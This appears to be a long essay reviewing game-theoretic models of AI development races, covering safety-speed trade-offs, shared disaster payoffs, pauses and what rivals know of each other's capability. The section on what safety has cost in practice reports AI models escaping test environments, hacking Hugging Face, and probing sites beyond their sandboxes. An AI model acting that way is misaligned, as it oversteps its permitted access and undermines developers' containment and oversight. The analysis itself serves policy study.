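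Monitoring can make developers too cautious, judged by what they earn. Suppose an unsafe team has a 50% chance in each round of being caught and losing that round's income. Safe behaviour then spreads even if there is no risk of a setback. But with a 20% risk of a setback, two unsafe teams would earn 1.2 each per round, compared with 1 each for two safe teams. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races.

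That advice depends on defining social welfare as the average payoff of the developers. If an unsafe product could also hurt its users or bystanders, unsafe development would become harmful at a lower level of risk than the model indicates. So the recommendation needs a premise about who bears the harm as well as one about what developers give up for safety.

Cimpeanu and colleagues drop the assumption that every developer is equally likely to race against every other. On a square grid, where each developer competes with its four neighbours, the results are almost the same. On networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour becomes much less common in the short race's dilemma zone, although some need for regulation remains. Making a small number of the best-connected developers permanently safe leads many others to act safely too. In the long race,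 one such developer in a thousand is usually enough to make the whole population safe, even when the developers would earn more by taking risks.

This happens because well-connected developers collect payoffs from many races, which makes others more likely to copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide payoffs by the number of connections, the results roughly match those on the grid. The simulations also involve at least 100 developers. They may be informative about the thousands of companies that build AI products, but in a race between three or five leading labs, one careful lab has few potential imitators to influence.

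### Safety and speed share a budget

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, safety slows a firm down only by using up limited resources that the firm could have spent on speed. If more firms divide the same total resources, they shift more of those resources towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

A much simpler game shows how this works. Each lab spends a share x of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all the labs' spending on speed, and if it wins, its AI causes a disaster with probability x. Only a safe win is worth anything. Suppose three labs each spend 40% on speed. If one lab moved another percentage point of its budget to speed, its chance of winning would rise by about 1.7% of its current value. Its chance of a safe outcome if it won would fall from 60% to 59%, a relative drop of about 1.7%.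 These effects cancel out, so no lab gains by changing its spending, and 40% is an equilibrium. The equilibrium share is 33% with two labs and 44% with five. The risk of disaster equals the share spent on speed, so it rises as labs join.

Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's three economists, explains why firms above the critical market size race for an AGI with negative expected value (quoted by UChicago Harris, 2026, the public policy school where she and a coauthor work). She says a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose a safe win is worth 100, every firm loses 150 in a catastrophe, and AGI has a 50% chance of causing one. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose 25. But if its rivals will build AGI anyway, a firm with a one-in-three chance of winning will join, because it expects to lose 58 by joining and 75 by staying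 out.

In this model, extra resources always bring AGI closer. They also make it safer below the critical market size, where firms still expect to gain from AGI, and more dangerous above it. A limit on computing power could therefore help in a crowded market and backfire in one with few firms. UChicago Harris also says that if one firm can convincingly promise to put more into safety, its rivals should respond by slowing down.

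Scarcity is a good argument for part of this premise. Labs have to divide their resources between safety and speed because chips, electricity and experienced researchers are all limited. By the standard used for the other premises, the need to divide a budget counts as derived. Gan's model fixes the safety share at 5%, so labs in it can't choose how to divide theirs.

But the budget argument establishes a conflict between safety and speed only if safety and capability work don't help each other, and that premise needs separate evidence. A lab can't spend the same dollar twice, but a dollar spent on safety might also help it move faster, just as better brakes may help a carmaker with a limited budget sell faster cars.

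### Waiting to understand the technology

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when states will deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. A state can wait and learn more, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a less capable version that it understands better. The trade-off arises because people usually learn how to make something work before they learn all the ways it can fail.

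Stafford and colleagues find that a state far behind its rival doesn't use the risky technology, because it has little to gain from the gamble. The same is true if the two states are only moderately hostile. If they are very hostile and the follower is not far behind, the follower is willing to cut corners on safety for a chance of winning. If it then catches up, the shared risk falls, because it no longer needs the gamble. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a small lead was dangerous when everyone could see it.

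They also find that making a technology safer can lead states to take more risk with it, which is called risk compensation. For example, suppose a state values winning at 100, losing at 50 and a disaster at 0. It can deploy a cautious version with a 5% risk of disaster or the newest version with a 30% risk. If there is no disaster, the state has a 40% chance of winning with the cautious version and a 70% chance with the newest. The cautious version is worth 66.5 on average and the newest 59.5, so the state chooses the cautious one.

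If safety researchers then reduce the newest version's risk from 30% to 20%, that version becomes worth 68, so the state switches to it and the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 20%. The research would have to get the newest version's risk below 5% to make the world safer. If the state instead considered losing as bad as a disaster, it would have chosen the newest version from the start, and the same research would reduce the actual risk from 30% to 20%. Stafford and colleagues conclude that risk compensation is a problem when competitors are not already deploying the riskiest technologies.

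The research group Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version of a related model by Trager, Bova and others. In *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, the group describes cases where competition completely cancels out a safety breakthrough, but it considers it highly unlikely in practice that safety research would increase the total risk, because in that model an increase requires quite restrictive assumptions. The total risk rises in the example above partly because the state has only two versions to choose from, so it has to make a big jump.

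In the simple budget game, competition can also cancel out a safety breakthrough. If a breakthrough halves the danger that comes with any given share of spending on speed, the three labs raise that share from 40% to 80%, and the risk stays at 40%. If it instead removes four-fifths of the danger, the risk falls to 20%, because the labs put everything into speed and have nothing more to shift. Modeling Cooperation describes the same pattern, in which safety gains are certain to reduce risk once companies reach a "performance boundary", where further performance is prohibitively expensive.

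A safer system may also be less useful for winning, no matter how long its developer waits. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), players decide how tightly to restrict a technology that they will later use against each other. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but the technology less powerful. In any pure-strategy equilibrium, where nobody randomises, all players choose the same restrictions, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others. A developer's caution may therefore be a poor guide to how safe its technology will be. Development can be dangerous even if everybody cares far more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning.

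The argument for waiting rests partly on facts about AI, since its premise would be false if a developer could fully check a new model on the day it finished training. The need to learn can therefore fairly be called derived, although the same argument applies to most new technologies. The time this learning takes and the capability lost by using a well-understood version are still stipulated.

### If safety work also makes products better

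Miles Brundage's suggestion that safety and capability might support each other affects the three versions of the trade-off differently.

If careful teams are as fast as careless ones, safe behaviour spreads at any risk above zero in Han and colleagues' short race. If careful teams are faster, perhaps because they spend less time repairing mistakes, they take the whole prize. Customers who reward safety make less difference. The model already includes a similar incentive, since an unsafe team that is found out loses its income for the round. But that team can still win the final prize, however often it is found out, so exposure has almost no effect when the race is short.

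In the simple budget game, where safety and speed share a budget, labs can stop cutting corners even when safety spending adds much less speed than spending on speed directly. Suppose every dollar a lab spends on safety also adds as much speed as 20 cents spent directly on speed. The three labs then put 25% of their budgets into speed instead of 40%, and the risk falls to 25%. At 40 cents, they put everything into safety and the risk falls to zero. With any number of labs, 50 cents is enough to bring the risk to zero.

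The kind of safety research therefore matters as well as the amount. A breakthrough that halved the danger from spending on speed left the risk at 40%, because the labs responded by going faster. A benefit worth 20 cents for each dollar spent on safety reduced the risk by more than a third, because it made safety less costly. The exact figures depend on the simple formulas used, unlike the difference in incentives.

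If understanding a system also makes it more capable, the cautious version need not be the weaker one. In the example with two versions, a cautious version that won 70% of the time would be worth about 81, far more than the newest version at either level of risk. The pressure from delay is harder to remove, because even tests that greatly improve a product may take three months, and a rival could win in that time. A better product removes this pressure only if the developer expects to still be in the race when the tests end.

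Useful safety research could also increase the danger if it helps researchers build more capable technology. Modeling Cooperation notes that its model leaves out such advances. They would move the performance boundary outwards and give companies room to take more risk again, though Modeling Cooperation expects less risk compensation in this case than when companies are far from the boundary.

### What safety has cost in practice

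In 2026, leading AI companies began to publish some of the figures that winner-take-all models lack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models themselves use, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power.

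This is the clearest measurement for the shared-budget version of the trade-off, because the company could have used the same chips for research. It can also be converted into a speed penalty. If all of a lab's computing power went to monitored work, and progress were proportional to computing power, an unmonitored lab would be 1.2 times as fast. In Han and colleagues' short race, the dilemma zone would then run from 0.17 to 0.72. Labs use a lot of their computing power for other things, so the penalty from monitoring alone should be smaller.

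Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams after its models escaped from test environments in three incidents, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI again pauses frontier model training"), a 2026 report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. If the report is right, this is a direct example of a company moving resources from products to safety. But the report doesn't show how much product work Anthropic lost, or whether more reliable systems later made up for the loss.

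The evidence on how safety affects development time comes mainly from pauses in training. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

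OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1. On September 20, an agent in a test environment found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models but kept ChatGPT available. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to have to pause again.

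These pauses fit the waiting version best, because OpenAI stopped until it had better evidence and controls. A few days before the second pause ended, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, the delay would depend on how quickly a developer could gather convincing evidence, and one that already understood its model well might hardly have to wait.

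The two pauses add up to about 25 of the 92 days between July 1 and October 1. If all progress had stopped on those days, a lab that didn't pause would have been 1.37 times as fast over the three months. That figure is probably too high because other research continued, but it leaves out the longer hold on the largest run. The quarter was also unusually bad, so the figure would be a poor estimate of how much safety normally slows a lab.

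It is also unclear whether to count these 25 days as time lost to safety, because OpenAI paused after its earlier safeguards had failed. A lab with better containment might have lost no time. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic says its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. If so, more safety work early on would save time later, and the speed penalty over a whole year could be close to zero or even negative.

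Anthropic's record makes that claim harder to accept as it stands. The incidents in the Chinese report happened during outside security tests with faulty network isolation, so Anthropic may fairly put part of the blame on the test setup. But according to the same report, Anthropic paused non-essential training and froze some of its training environments afterwards. The two companies' experience is better evidence that failures cause delays than that either company has found a level of safety that saves as much time as it takes.

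OpenAI believes its pause set it back in the race, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A company that wants its rivals to accept the same rules has a reason to emphasise that setback. Still, OpenAI paused twice in three months without waiting for an agreement, which a model where every delay hands the whole prize to a rival would not predict.

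These figures cover computing power, staff and time. They don't measure how much less capable a safer model is, which one would need to know to put numbers into *Competitively Irresponsible* or the choice between versions in Stafford and colleagues' model. They also don't compare similar labs with and without the same safeguards, so they can't separate the burden of precautions from the benefit of avoiding accidents.

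OpenAI applies its strictest security requirements to Astra, its most capable line of models at the time, and to models built for cyber work. If other labs do the same, the burden of safety will grow with capability and fall most heavily on whoever is ahead. Most of the race models leave this out. In Han and colleagues' model, for example, every safe team bears the same penalty from start to finish. A penalty that grew along the way would help careless followers catch up with a careful leader, and would give the leader more reason to want the same rules for everyone.

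## Who causes the disaster and who suffers it

Two race models with the same prize and the same reward for speed can still give different results for corner-cutting, because the players rank the possible outcomes differently. In Han and colleagues' model, a setback wipes out only the unsafe team's earnings, while in the 2013 model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing. When the harm is shared, a careful player can suffer from its rival's carelessness, so sharing it may not necessarily give everyone more reason to be careful.

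### A setback for one lab or a disaster for both

The first game between two labs has a prize of 100 and a 20% chance of disaster after a fast lab's win. Suppose a disaster also reduces the payoff by 500, either for the lab that caused it or for both labs. The table gives one lab's average payoff.

| | Causer pays, rival careful | Causer pays, rival fast | Both pay, rival careful | Both pay, rival fast |
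|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab careful | 50 | 0 | 50 | −100 |
| Lab fast | −20 | −10 | −20 | −60 |

If only the lab that causes a disaster suffers from it, each lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so both are careful. If both labs suffer, a lab with a fast rival faces a 20% chance of disaster however it behaves, so it does better by trying to win. The game then has two equilibria, one with both labs careful and one with both fast.

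Making a shared disaster worse does nothing to deter a lab whose rival is fast. If the harm rises to 5,000, that lab averages −1,000 by being careful and −960 by being fast, so being fast is still better by 40. If the rival is careful, being fast is better only when the harm is below 150. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that figure, and above it both labs being careful is also an equilibrium. If only the lab that causes the disaster suffers it, both labs being fast is no longer an equilibrium once the harm exceeds 400.

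Gan's model falls between these cases, because a lab that slows down removes its own part of the shared hazard even if the others don't.

### How bad a disaster has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, applies this reasoning to the choice between building superintelligence and not building it. If neither side builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If somebody builds, there is a probability q that the winner loses control of its AI, which costs each side D. Otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses the same amount. Building while the other side holds back is worthwhile only if

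q < W/(W + D).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at a 50% chance of doom. If doom is nine times as bad, the crossover is at 10%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the crossover and a stag hunt, also called an assurance game, above it.

The essay replies to two writers who think states cannot agree to stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country months behind might never catch up, which would make any agreement unstable. Hunter Ash argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%", because building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. The essay points out that the harm of losing does not appear in the crossover formula, because a side that is sure its rival will hold back has no reason to fear losing.

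That is correct, but few governments are ever sure. Suppose q is 20%, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises to 71%. Aschenbrenner's fear therefore makes the good equilibrium harder to reach, but it doesn't turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

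*The Hopium Wars* describes a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one builds AGI. It argues that this would happen because people are closer to building AGI than to working out how to control it. In the essay's game, this corresponds to a q close to 100%, where winning is worth almost nothing and neither side is tempted to build alone.

Roussel and colleagues calculate how costly a loss of control must be for a moratorium to hold. A safe win is worth 1 to a state and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner. Losing control of a superintelligence costs both states C. A state that pauses has a safety level s of 1, and a state that races has a safety level of 0.85. State i's average payoff against state j is

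P(i wins) × [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + P(j wins) × [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C].

The chance of winning comes from a logistic contest function with a parameter σ (sigma). When σ is small, small advantages are decisive. At σ = 0.1, racing raises a state's chance of beating an equally capable rival that pauses from 50% to 82%. At σ = 0.2, it raises the chance to 68%. For two equally capable states, the formula gives these thresholds:

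| | Mutual pausing is stable if C is above | Mutual racing is stable if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, a loss of control has to be 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good before a moratorium can hold. It has to be nearly nine times as bad before a state would pause while its rival raced. Between these values, the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one of the two states always wins, so it would be safer to read the last row as the effect of a less decisive race.

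If one state is well ahead, it may pause while its rival races. Suppose W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If C is 2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival races because it has little to lose. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". The rival wins 38% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced. If C is above 3.6, both states pause. A clear lead can therefore make a moratorium the only equilibrium at a much lower C than when the states are level.

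The formula also uses the assumed 15% risk as the speed advantage of racing, so it affects the result in two ways. If the risk were 30%, pausing would be stable from C = 0.6, but mutual racing would also remain stable until C reached 21. If it were 5%, pausing would be stable from C = 2.9 and mutual racing until C reached 5.2. A higher risk therefore makes it easier for states to agree to stop racing but gives each state less reason to stop alone.

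The formula also assumes a generous reward for pausing. When both states pause, one of them still gets a perfectly safe superintelligence, so equally capable states average 0.5 each at W = 1. In the August essay, nobody builds anything if both sides hold back. If a state valued a permanent halt at 0.25 instead, mutual pausing would be stable only if C were above 3.6, rather than 1.6. The stability of mutual pausing therefore depends heavily on where states rank "nobody builds it" among the outcomes.

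Roussel and colleagues argue that both sides would share the disaster, because a loss of control over superintelligence would threaten the developer and its rival alike. They also argue that C can be above 1, because human extinction would outweigh any strategic gain. Both premises therefore count as derived, but Roussel and colleagues leave the size of C open. To show that governments increasingly see it as large, they cite an open letter with over 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, a declaration by 28 countries and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The other evidence shows that many people are worried, but not whether any government's C is closer to 1 or to 9.

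### How far labs would cut safety

A game with two options can't show how careless labs would become. In the unpublished article *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that labs are unlikely to end up at very low levels of safety. According to the AI-generated abstract in the article's catalogue entry, this is because a lab that cuts safety to get ahead may cause a disaster, or the other lab may develop and control the AI anyway.

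Suppose, for example, that a lab values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 80 and a disaster at 0. If two equally matched labs are each 80% likely to produce a safe AI, each has an expected payoff of 72. A lab that cuts its safety to 79% gains if its chance of winning rises from 50% to more than 53.3%. But if each lab is only 5% likely to produce a safe AI, each has an expected payoff of 4.5, and a lab that cuts its safety to 4% can expect only 4 even if the cut makes it certain to win. The lower a lab's safety already is, the larger the share of its remaining chance of success that a one-point cut removes.

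In *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a developer should move money from safety to capabilities only if the proportional fall in its chance of a safe AI, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is less than the proportional loss from a rival's victory. That loss is 20% in the example above. If a rival's success were worth nothing, the loss would be 100%, and developers would be tempted to cut corners much more often.

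The conclusion also requires that small cuts have small effects on who wins. If a lab at 5% could guarantee a win by cutting to 4.9%, it would average 4.9 instead of 4.5, and its rival would have the same reason to undercut it. In the 2013 model, where the higher score always wins, safety approaches zero when two teams have nearly equal capabilities and know it. *Competitively Irresponsible* also finds high recklessness when a dangerous technology gives the most reckless developer a very effective advantage.

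Ord's abstract also lists alternatives that would be better for all the labs, such as choosing at random which lab drops out, or enforcing an agreement to publish safety research. Suppose the two labs in the example would otherwise race at 50% safety, averaging 45 each. If they toss a coin and the loser drops out, the other can take full precautions, and each lab averages 90 before the toss. The loser has little reason to break the deal, because it gets 80 by staying out and only 50 by re-entering at 50% safety, even if it is certain to win. But if each lab valued the other's success at only 20, the loser would do better by re-entering.

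The whole argument depends on the premise that labs would much prefer a rival's success to a disaster. The fact that an AI disaster would be terrible supports this premise, but whether it holds also depends on how much each lab would mind losing.

### When the danger grows with the best AI

The games so far have a single moment when somebody wins and the AI either works or doesn't. In Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model, two firms instead earn profits continuously and choose their speed at every instant, from a complete stop to full speed. A safety threshold rises steadily at less than full speed. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm's AI stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters happen) can grow with the AI's distance from the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

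Pacing in this model means moving forward along the threshold, exactly as fast as safety allows. Three different things can happen, depending on the hazard:

- At low hazard, racing together is more profitable than pacing together, even after allowing for the disaster. The firms wouldn't want to pace even if they could sign a binding agreement.
- At intermediate hazard, both firms prefer pacing together. But a leader whose rival keeps racing gives up its lead by slowing down, and the rival soon takes the frontier past the threshold anyway. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
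- At high hazard, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. The leader's AI sets the danger for both firms, so until the rival catches up, the leader can buy a period of safety that is worth more to it than the lost ground.

Firm i's profit at each moment is exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i and A_j are the two firms' capabilities. So α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. If safety advances at a fraction g of full speed, the boundaries between the three cases are

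(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

The lower boundary is the extra profit growth when both firms race instead of pacing. The upper boundary is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down alone, while its rival's progress keeps hurting its profits as before. The gap between them is (1 − g)β, so racing and pacing coexist only because each firm's progress hurts the other's profits.

To put Fudenberg and Koh's example in annual terms, suppose the firms discount future profits at 30% a year. At full speed, a firm's own progress adds 20% a year to its profits and takes 10% a year from its rival's. Safety advances at half that speed. Racing together raises each firm's profits by 10% a year and pacing together raises them by 5%, so the lower boundary is a disaster rate of 5% a year. A leader that slows down alone gives up 10% a year, which is the upper boundary. The table gives the value of each path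 in years of current profit, for firms that start level at the threshold and face a constant disaster rate above it.

| Disaster rate above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.3 | 4.0 | Racing |
| 9% a year | 3.4 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% a year | 3.1 | 4.0 | Pacing |

If the rate grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

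One of their examples shows why the leader's choice in the middle case depends on whether it trusts its rival. The leader is at the threshold, one year of full-speed progress ahead, and the effective hazard is 9%. If it races, its future is worth 3.45 years of current profit. If it slows down until its rival catches up, its future is worth 3.70 years if the rival then paces too, and 3.40 if the rival keeps racing. Compared with racing, slowing down therefore gains the leader five times as much if the rival paces as it loses if the rival doesn't.

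"Only pacing" in the last row applies to firms that start at or near the threshold. If they are already far above it, pausing leaves them exposed to danger for a long time, because their existing AI remains dangerous. At a constant hazard of 12% a year, two evenly matched firms would rather race forever than wait if safety needed more than about 1.9 years to catch up. A high hazard can therefore lead firms to hold back early but not later.

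Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 2.5% and 5% a year, because the firms would give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. In Stafford and colleagues' model, safer technology could lead states to take more risk, whereas in this model it narrows the difference in speed between a careful firm and a reckless one.

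Fudenberg and Koh assume the size of the disaster and how the firms share it, rather than deriving either from features of AI. In their model, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. They note that firms that also counted the harm to society would find it easier to pace. Leaving out this harm matters most at low hazard, where racing is best for the firms but could still be terrible for everyone else.

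Modelers also choose where the hazard comes from, and the same two economists made a different choice two months earlier. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the risk comes from developing new technology, not from having it, so a firm that stops can keep its profits without further danger from its own work. Stopping is also irreversible. Suppose two firms have the profits from the example above, and the hazard rises as the technology advances. They would do best if both stopped when the risk reached 10% a year, but they continue until it reaches 20%, even if each immediately sees what the other does. If one stopped at 10%, the other could continue alone, adding 20% a year to its own profits, and the firm that had stopped could not restart in response.

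Whether an AI pause removes the danger therefore depends on where the danger comes from. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, the danger came from development, and stopping that work ended it. The September model better fits cases where people are already using a dangerous AI model or thieves have already copied it.

### If the rival will not wait

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the most pessimistic conclusion, that even the risk of an enormous shared disaster deters no one. In its model, two players each decide whether to deploy an AGI or let the other deploy first. The AGI is safe with probability π. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the AGI is safe, gets a prize V, while the other gets nothing. If the AGI is unsafe, both lose D.

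Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, the AGI is 80% likely to be safe, and each player loses 500 in a catastrophe. The first to deploy gets −30 on average and the other gets −100, so a player expects to lose by deploying but to lose more if the rival deploys first. If each player instead loses 5,000 in a catastrophe, the averages are −930 and −1,000, and being first is still better by 70. The difference stays the same because a player's expected loss from the catastrophe is the same whoever deploys first.

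When the second player gets nothing, being first is better than being second if V is above I/π, which is 12.5 here. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V is above

(I + (1 − π)D)/π,

which is 137.5 when the catastrophe costs 500 and 1,262.5 when it costs 5,000. The paper calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". The worse the catastrophe, the wider the region becomes.

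The same cancellation appeared in the first table for a lab with a fast rival. If neither player deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −30, but the paper compares only going first with going second. For a nuclear standoff, by contrast, it gives a player that waits a payoff of 0, so a more destructive war does deter a first strike. The paper treats AGI differently because, it argues, nobody could retaliate against a player that already had a safe one. That explains why a rival might be tempted to deploy, but it doesn't show that the rival would deploy at a loss if it expected the other player to wait.

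*Strategic Preemption* also disagrees here with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon from the research organisation RAND. It summarises their result as showing that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misalignment is greater than the first-mover advantage. It replies that their players choose before the race begins, whereas its own players are already racing and can take the rival's acceleration for granted. Another RAND author, Root (2026), also finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding existential and systemic risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement is mainly about whether a player can still influence its rival, and much less about how bad the disaster would be.

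The cancellation also requires both players' AGIs to be equally safe. Suppose the rival would deploy slightly later, after more safety research, and its AGI would be 82% safe instead of 80%. If a catastrophe costs 5,000, waiting now has an average payoff of −900, compared with −930 for going first, so the player waits. In the same paper, longer research always makes AGI safer, so a later deployment should be safer.

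A larger catastrophe can also increase the incentive to race. If a player thinks its own AGI would be two percentage points safer than its rival's, a potential loss of 5,000 from catastrophe adds 100 to the value of going first. The paper calls this the "saviour premium". Because of it, the developers who fear a catastrophe most may race hardest if each also thinks it is the most careful, though they can't all be right.

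The shared disaster in *Strategic Preemption* counts as a derived premise. The paper doesn't specify the size of the disaster, and it doesn't need to, because its result covers disasters of any size. The conclusion depends on the premises that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't and that the rival's AGI will be just as dangerous. The paper gives some reasons for expecting a rival to hurry, but in its main model it assumes without argument that the two AGIs are equally dangerous.

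Two remedies follow from the same calculation. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI pay a penalty, so that part of the shared harm falls on them alone. With the numbers above, a penalty of more than 350 would make going second better. The paper acknowledges that nobody could collect the penalty after an extinction, but argues that it would still deter developers, because they can't tell beforehand whether a failure would be survivable. The other remedy is to share the prize. If the second player got 44% of it, going first would no longer be the better choice.

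### Whether states are in a prisoner's dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object to treating the rivalry between states as a prisoner's dilemma. They start from the payoffs a supporter of racing might assume and revise them in two steps. Each state's payoffs are as follows, with revised figures after the arrows.

| | Rival doesn't race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
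| State doesn't race | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 → 3 | 2 → 1 |

They lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because they think a race would greatly increase several risks. A misaligned AGI might take over, and a state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might start a preventive war. Political institutions and safety research also need time to adapt. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also much less useful if a state is unwilling to stop when a model fails them.

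Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. Besides the theft that Arbel and Tokson warn about, a rival that fell behind could sabotage the leader's data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their arguments for both changes on features of AI and of states. They say that only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers.

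Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the racers' own assumptions in a similar way. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, a race gives the trailing state a reason to start a war. They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma and should cooperate to control development.

The revised payoffs support less than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim. The first change leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. Under the second, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races. Racing is still the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will race, because against a racing rival it gives 1 instead of 0. Their discussion supports a stronger revision. If one state racing alone raises the risk of a shared catastrophe, that state's payoff should be below 3, which would make mutual restraint a strict equilibrium.

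Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves state the best reply to their argument, which is that the rival may race anyway. Most of the danger would then exist whatever a state did, so racing would add only a little risk and make the state much less likely to be dominated by its rival. This reply applies the reasoning of *Strategic Preemption* to governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to do so. They don't say whether a state should race if its rival is certain to.

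With their revised payoffs, the strength of that answer depends on how much influence a state has over its rival's choice. If the rival is 90% likely to race when the state races and 40% likely when it holds back, the state averages 1.2 by racing and 1.8 by holding back. Holding back remains better as long as it lowers the rival's probability of racing to below 60%. If the rival is 70% likely to race either way, the state averages 1.6 by racing and 0.9 by holding back.

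Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that states were not yet in a race to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little and researchers still moved between countries. Rendall and colleagues judged China similarly in October 2026, which suggests that the American government could still influence what China does. The same case is harder to make for the leading companies, which are already competing closely.

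Even so, the companies' hurry doesn't show that hurrying is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to chess champions who play chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

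## What rivals know about each other's capability

With the payoffs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose, a state should hold back only if doing so makes its rival less likely to race, which requires the rival to notice the restraint. Race models mostly reduce this problem to knowledge of capability, meaning how good each side is at building the technology. The best-known claim about such knowledge, from *Racing to the Precipice*, is that it makes a race more dangerous.

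The claim that the race gets more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capability holds only for certain values of enmity and of μ, the maximum capability. It also depends on the rules that the team with the highest score always wins and that every team chooses its safety level once, with no chance to react. Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the first rule, Fudenberg and Koh dropped the second, and in both cases more knowledge can make the race safer.

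### A race the stronger side can lose

Emery-Xu and colleagues published their model in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* (online November 2023, print 2024). It has two states instead of any number of teams but keeps most of the 2013 model's rules, so a state's performance is still its capability minus its safety.

The model adds luck through the logistic formula, with decisiveness m. If two states are level and one gives up a tenth of its safety, that state's chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5% when m is 1, to 65% when m is 6, and to 88% when m is 20.

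If neither state knows any capability, including its own, both choose the safety level

s = μ/(2ηq),

up to a maximum of 1. Here η (eta) is enmity, and q is the probability that a random capability still lies between 0 and μ after one adds the luck in the contest. The more luck matters, the smaller q becomes and the more safety the states choose. In their main example, Emery-Xu and colleagues set μ to 1.44 and enmity to 0.9. The chance of disaster is then 20% if the leader always wins, 12% if m is 10, and 1% if m is 5. Below about 4.8, both states choose total safety.

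If each state knows only its own capability, stronger states choose more safety, as in the 2013 model, and most of the danger comes from weak states that happen to win. This case is never safer than the one where no state knows any state's capability, including its own.

### Learning that the race is close

If both capabilities are public, each state knows whether it is in a close race. Consider two level states that both choose safety s. If one trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

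- Its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth ηs more to it than losing, so it gains mηsε/4.
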